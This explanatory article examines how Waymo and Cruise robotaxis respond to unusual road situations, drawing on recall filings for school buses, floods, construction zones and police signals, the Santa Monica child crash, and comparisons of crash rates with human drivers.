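Pulling over is sensible after an ordinary side collision because it clears the road and protects the passengers. But Cruise's software had to identify the type of collision before choosing this response, so the fallback depended on understanding the scene just when the software had failed to understand it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to its description of the defect, quoted by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the software might pull over when it should have stayed still after certain collisions, including with a person low on the ground in front of the car.

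A human driver who had felt the bump could have got out and looked. The nearest equivalent for a driverless car is to stay still until a remote worker has checked the cameras. According to the NTSB, a Waymo that hit a child in January 2026 stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote worker later directed it to the kerb. But a car that always waits for a person may be stuck in a dangerous place. Waymo writes that its cars are meant to pull over after a collision with or without a worker's confirmation, though the software still has to establish that nobody is underneath before the car moves.

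### Where stopping is dangerous

A stationary car on a motorway is a hazard. A driver approaching at 70 mph needs about 101 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction and hard braking on a dry road, and may not have that distance if a lorry hides the stopped car until the last moment. Slowing down sharply carries a similar risk, since traffic at 70 mph closes on a car doing 20 mph at 50 mph. The better fallback is usually to keep moving to the shoulder or an exit, but the car can do this only if it still understands enough of the road. Waymo's 2 mph tool is for cars that have stopped too soon, and at that speed even ten metres would take 11 seconds.

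A rail crossing needs a different exception. A train cannot steer round a car and needs a long distance to stop, so the car should wait before the tracks until there is room for it on the far side. If an alarm goes off when the car is already on the crossing, it should normally drive on. At 10 mph, it takes 3.4 seconds to cover 15 metres. Engineers can write this rule in advance because maps show where the crossings are.

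During the San Francisco power cut, the city sent driverless-car companies messages at 5:32 and 5:37 pm to avoid the area around a burning building. At 5:43 pm, dispatchers had to call Waymo about a car that was completely blocking a nearby street and had held up a fire crew. Firefighters who find a driverless car in their way first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car, they may have to drive it away themselves.

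Moving a stopped car can take a while even when it goes well. In 2026, an officer had to move a Waymo while police responded to a shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that it took about 30 seconds to get into the car and almost a minute more to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a car park. Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. A stop that protects the passengers can therefore endanger someone the car's sensors have never detected, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

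### Limiting where and when cars drive

A company can avoid some of these situations by restricting the operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are allowed to drive. Keeping cars off motorways avoids the danger of stopping in fast traffic, and suspending service in snow avoids snow-covered lane markings. Lower speeds make the remaining surprises easier to handle. A company can also map a small area in detail, including its rail crossings and the places where a car can safely pull over.

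Regulators can impose such limits too. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in November 2026 after California banned them, calling the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety".

However, people can exclude only the conditions they have thought of, such as snow or roads above a certain speed limit. The duck, the ball and the pedestrian thrown into the next lane could all appear on an approved street in good weather.

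Restricting a car to a smaller domain makes driving safer, but it also makes a smaller share of alarms correct. If the restriction reduces novel scenes from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 and the monitor stays the same, only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct, instead of one in 100, because the cars encounter fewer novel scenes but raise almost as many false alarms. Engineers may then be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, which would cause the monitor to miss some of the novel scenes that remain.

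Conditions can also change while the cars are out. San Francisco was an approved area on the morning of the power cut, and its streets were still mapped that evening. After Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 pm, it still had to park its cars or bring them back through the affected streets. The city received the most reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 pm.

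## What robotaxis have met on public roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. The incident led to one of five recalls that Waymo filed between December 2025 and November 2026 because of how its cars behaved in less common situations.

Waymo owns all of its cars, so a recall usually means updating their software or restricting where they drive. The company writes the recall reports that the regulator NHTSA publishes, and outsiders cannot check them against the cars' data. The reports are still the best public evidence of whether a car failed to detect something, misjudged what it meant or chose the wrong action.

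### Flood water

The car in the April incident detected the hazard but chose the wrong action. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on faster roads. Slowing was enough when a woman was chasing a duck around the road, but deep water is already in the car's path, so the car has to stop or turn back.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It still had no permanent remedy on 11 May, when the regulator sent the letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The restrictions make another incident less likely, but they don't improve the car's decision when it meets an unforecast flood. Flooded roads are uncommon but do occur, and human drivers enter them too.

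### Freeway construction zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more such events occurred on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached the point where the lanes merged.

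NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car might have identified the cones correctly and still driven between them to avoid another hazard, which better detection alone would not have prevented. The report joins the two causes with "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the seven cars made each error.

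Waymo's new software was meant to correct both problems. It also slows the car when it may already be in a construction zone, which helps if the first two corrections fail. Waymo also added better information about planned closures and more remote help. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three were probably those in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), which describes cars entering a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

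California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The department noted that the new incidents came after restrictions and repairs prompted by the incidents in May. Waymo then suspended freeway driving throughout the United States. It had previously allowed freeway driving in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

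On 19 November, Waymo also filed a recall over closed freeway lanes, without a remedy. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances and knows of no resulting collisions or injuries. But in June, TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* had argued that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways. Both descriptions can be right, since closures are common but their layouts vary.

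### Police on the road

A second freeway incident contributed to California's order. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic so that crews ahead can clear debris or a crash. A Waymo tried to pass the police cars and drove briefly onto the shoulder before officers blocked it.

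The car presumably detected the police vehicles, since it tried to get round them, but it seems to have missed what their movements meant. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls meeting a traffic break for the first time after moving to California. Hogan did not recognise it but slowed down and stayed behind, assuming that a police officer swerving about with lights on did not want anyone to overtake. Of the incidents here, this is the most like the ball in the road, because a driver can respond correctly by working out why somebody would behave that way.

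The other November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo might stop for an officer's signal but not stay stopped, according to Sina Auto's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). The recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer, who was then briefly hidden from its view. This looks like a failure to remember an instruction, because an order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight. Suchan and colleagues designed their program to remember hidden road users for a similar reason, though it tracked their positions and not their instructions.

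Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall. Drivers learn hand signals before their test, so the signal was not new. Officers at busy junctions also routinely disappear from view for a moment.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this happened:

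1. The software includes features that keep the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. While waiting for a school bus, a car with this release could wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It then drove past the bus to get out of the way.

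The car detected the bus and began to respond correctly, but then misjudged what the bus needed and prioritised clearing the way over staying still. The features for priority vehicles had existed before August without causing this behaviour, so a change to one part of the software had exposed a problem in another.

The first known incident was on 22 September 2025. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. It updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December.

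The incidents continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy has worked. The Machine Record, a public register of mishaps with commercial robots, reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025.

The update may still have helped. Only eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. Suppose the cars wrongly passed ten buses a week before the update and 2.5 a week afterwards. There would be 80 incidents in the first eight weeks and 90 in the following 36 school weeks, so most would come after the update even though it had cut the weekly rate by three-quarters. The fleet was also growing, so to measure the effect, investigators need to know how often the cars met stopped school buses in each period.

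At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. In Austin in January 2026, a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer about the bus's signals. The December recall could not have prevented that mistake, because it changed how the car balanced waiting against clearing the way.

Tech Brew notes that many situations that trouble robotaxis, including encounters with school buses, are too common to count as edge cases.

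### The five recalls compared

| Recall | Vehicles | Apparent error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Misjudged the bus's needs and moved off | Software, completed 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Detected the water but did not stop | Weather limits and map changes at first |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Missed the zone or gave other hazards priority | Software, completed 29 June 2026 |
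| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Not yet explained | In development |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Stopped but did not stay stopped | Software, completed 6 November 2026 |

News reports give different vehicle counts for the November recalls. One report gave 3,871, according to The Machine Record, but that is the figure from the June filing. Rivers gives 4,488 for both November recalls, and Sina Auto, using information published by NHTSA, gives the same number for the hand-signal recall.

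These totals count vehicles with the affected software, whether or not they made a mistake. The June recall covers 3,871 vehicles, but the filing describes only 13 cases of a car entering a construction zone. The rise from 3,067 to 4,488 therefore mostly reflects growth in Waymo's fleet rather than more widespread faults.

The recalls all involved familiar things, such as cones, water, police officers and school buses. Even a perfect detector of unknown objects would probably have prevented few of these incidents, because the cars mostly either failed to determine the right response or prioritized another goal.

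### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV. According to the company, the car detected the child at once and braked hard from about 17 mph to 6 mph before contact (TechCrunch, excerpted in Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits a Child Near an Elementary School in Santa Monica*).

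Waymo said that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. It did not publish an analysis of this crash.

The claim is plausible for a driver who approached at the same speed. With the hard braking assumed in the ball example, a car needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, but only 1.3 metres to slow to 14 mph. Waymo's hypothetical driver therefore started braking about 2.3 metres, or 0.3 seconds, later than the car. That is a short delay for a human. A driver who took a full second to react, compared with a fifth of a second for the car, would have hit the child at 17 mph.

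However, this comparison leaves out foresight. At 15 mph instead of 17, the car would have stopped just in time for a child appearing at the same distance. The driver with the one-second reaction would have needed to be going slower than about 9 mph. A tall parked vehicle near a school is a well-known warning that a child may step out, and it is unclear whether the car had already slowed for it. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating.

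The car's quick reaction probably made the injury less serious than it would have been with a typical driver at the same speed. Driving even more cautiously might have prevented the collision, but it would have delayed traffic on every street where SUVs were parked and no child appeared.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through June 2026. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance.

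Waymo calculates the human figures by multiplying the average crash rate in the areas where its cars operate by the distance they drove. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. The next table uses Waymo's figures for crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 241 | 12 |
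| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 57 | 34 |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 |
| Secondary crash | 30 | 19 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 23 | 3 |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 |
| Other | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 427 | 79 |

Intersection and single-vehicle crashes account for about four-fifths of the difference. Many of these crashes happen because a human driver runs a red light, looks the wrong way, falls asleep or has been drinking. A computer can avoid most of them by monitoring the road constantly and following familiar rules, without any ability to handle new events. The differences for head-on and secondary crashes are small enough to be due to chance.

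*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found a large advantage for Waymo. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same areas and years. It excluded freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human at the wheel.

Robotaxi companies have to report even minor contacts, while human drivers often don't report them. Researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from several companies. For each, they assessed whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They judged that 159 crashes definitely or possibly met this standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

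| Measure | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Crashes per million miles, Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Crashes per million miles, Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Crashes per million miles, San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than human drivers', but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. The overall result is much firmer, with a 95% confidence interval from a 60% to a 75% reduction. The evidence on pedestrians and cyclists is weak because Waymo had only one qualifying crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists.

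Deciding which crashes to count is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues included doubtful Waymo cases, which made the company look worse. Injury rates are harder to interpret because almost half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Fewer injuries are still a benefit, unless empty robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it out.

The average human driver is also a low standard in one respect, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A robotaxi can beat that average and still make mistakes that a careful driver would not. Critics quoted by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Fatal crashes are rare, and Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to establish how their rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers.

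Crash counts can also leave out what happens after a crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, who opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked hard but ran over the teenager's foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Staying still prolonged the harm in this case, though it is usually the safe response after a collision.

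Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other robotaxi companies publish little or no information about their mileage and no national rule requires them to. Amazon's Zoox had ten crashes in the study that met the police-reporting standard, with or without a human driver on board, but nobody can tell whether that is a high rate without knowing how far its cars drove. The study period ended before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in 2025, so Waymo's good results are no evidence about Tesla's safety.

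### Low crash rates and repeated failures

Most of the failures that led to the recalls don't appear in the crash figures. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026.

Even if unusual scenes did cause crashes, they would barely affect the average crash rate as long as they remained rare. Suppose that 100 miles in every million involve an unusual scene, and that a human driver crashes four times per million ordinary miles and 40 times per million unusual ones. Suppose also that a robotaxi crashes 70% less often than the human on ordinary miles but ten times as often on unusual ones. Over all miles, the robotaxi would still crash about 69% less often.

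| Crashes in a million miles | Human driver | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| In 999,900 ordinary miles | 4.000 | 1.200 |
| In 100 unusual miles | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| Total | 4.004 | 1.240 |

In this invented example, the robotaxi has 69% fewer crashes than the human overall, and it would have to crash about 700 times as often in unusual scenes to lose that advantage. This illustrates why a good average is weak evidence about how a car handles new events, and why a poor record on those events is weak evidence that the car is more dangerous overall.

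The average would be more misleading if crashes in unusual scenes were especially severe. A car that enters a closed lane at speed could hit several workers, which would be far worse than a crash that only bends a bumper.

Failures in a robotaxi fleet also tend to happen together. The 13 construction-zone events in the June filing took place on three days. When a human driver misreads a closure, the next driver will probably get it right, but Waymo's cars share their software, so if one mishandles a layout, the next is likely to mishandle it too. A fleet with a good record over 270 million miles can therefore still endanger the same road crew seven times in one day. The power cut in San Francisco caused a similar cluster of problems, with many cars requesting help at once.

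### Repairing one case at a time

Waymo has tried at least twice to fix how its cars handle freeway closures. It changed its operations after the incidents in Phoenix, but the Bay Area incidents followed a month later. A software update in June was supposed to improve the recognition of construction zones in general, but 11 more incidents followed in October and November, which suggests that the improvement did not carry over to every new layout.

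The 11 autumn incidents don't prove that the update failed, though. The recall filings don't give total freeway miles or the number of closures the cars handled correctly. If the fleet met ten times as many closures in the autumn as in the spring, 11 incidents could be a large improvement on 13. The autumn incidents may also have had a different cause, as the Austin incident did among the school-bus cases.

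Hogan expects companies to solve the remaining problems one by one, "recall by recall", much as people learn from experience. Ed Olson, the head of the robotaxi company May Mobility, disagrees, telling Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case doesn't work very well because cars keep encountering new ones. He thinks a 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons can handle an unfamiliar situation by reasoning about it, so a system that understood how people behave would need far less data.

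The traffic break supports Olson's argument, since Hogan handled one correctly without having seen one before. But 16-year-olds crash far more often than experienced drivers, partly because they fail to anticipate hazards, so the ability to reason about a new scene is not enough for safe driving. Waymo's cars show roughly the opposite pattern, driving excellently in ordinary traffic but making surprising errors around a police officer or a row of cones.

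The school-bus fault also complicates Hogan's approach, because it began with a software change unrelated to school buses. Any repair can likewise disturb something that already worked. Companies can reduce this risk by testing every update on all the situations that caused trouble before, a set that grows with every recall. To find out whether a repair generalises, they also have to test it on closures, officers and buses that the engineers did not use when making it, and compare the failure rates before and after.
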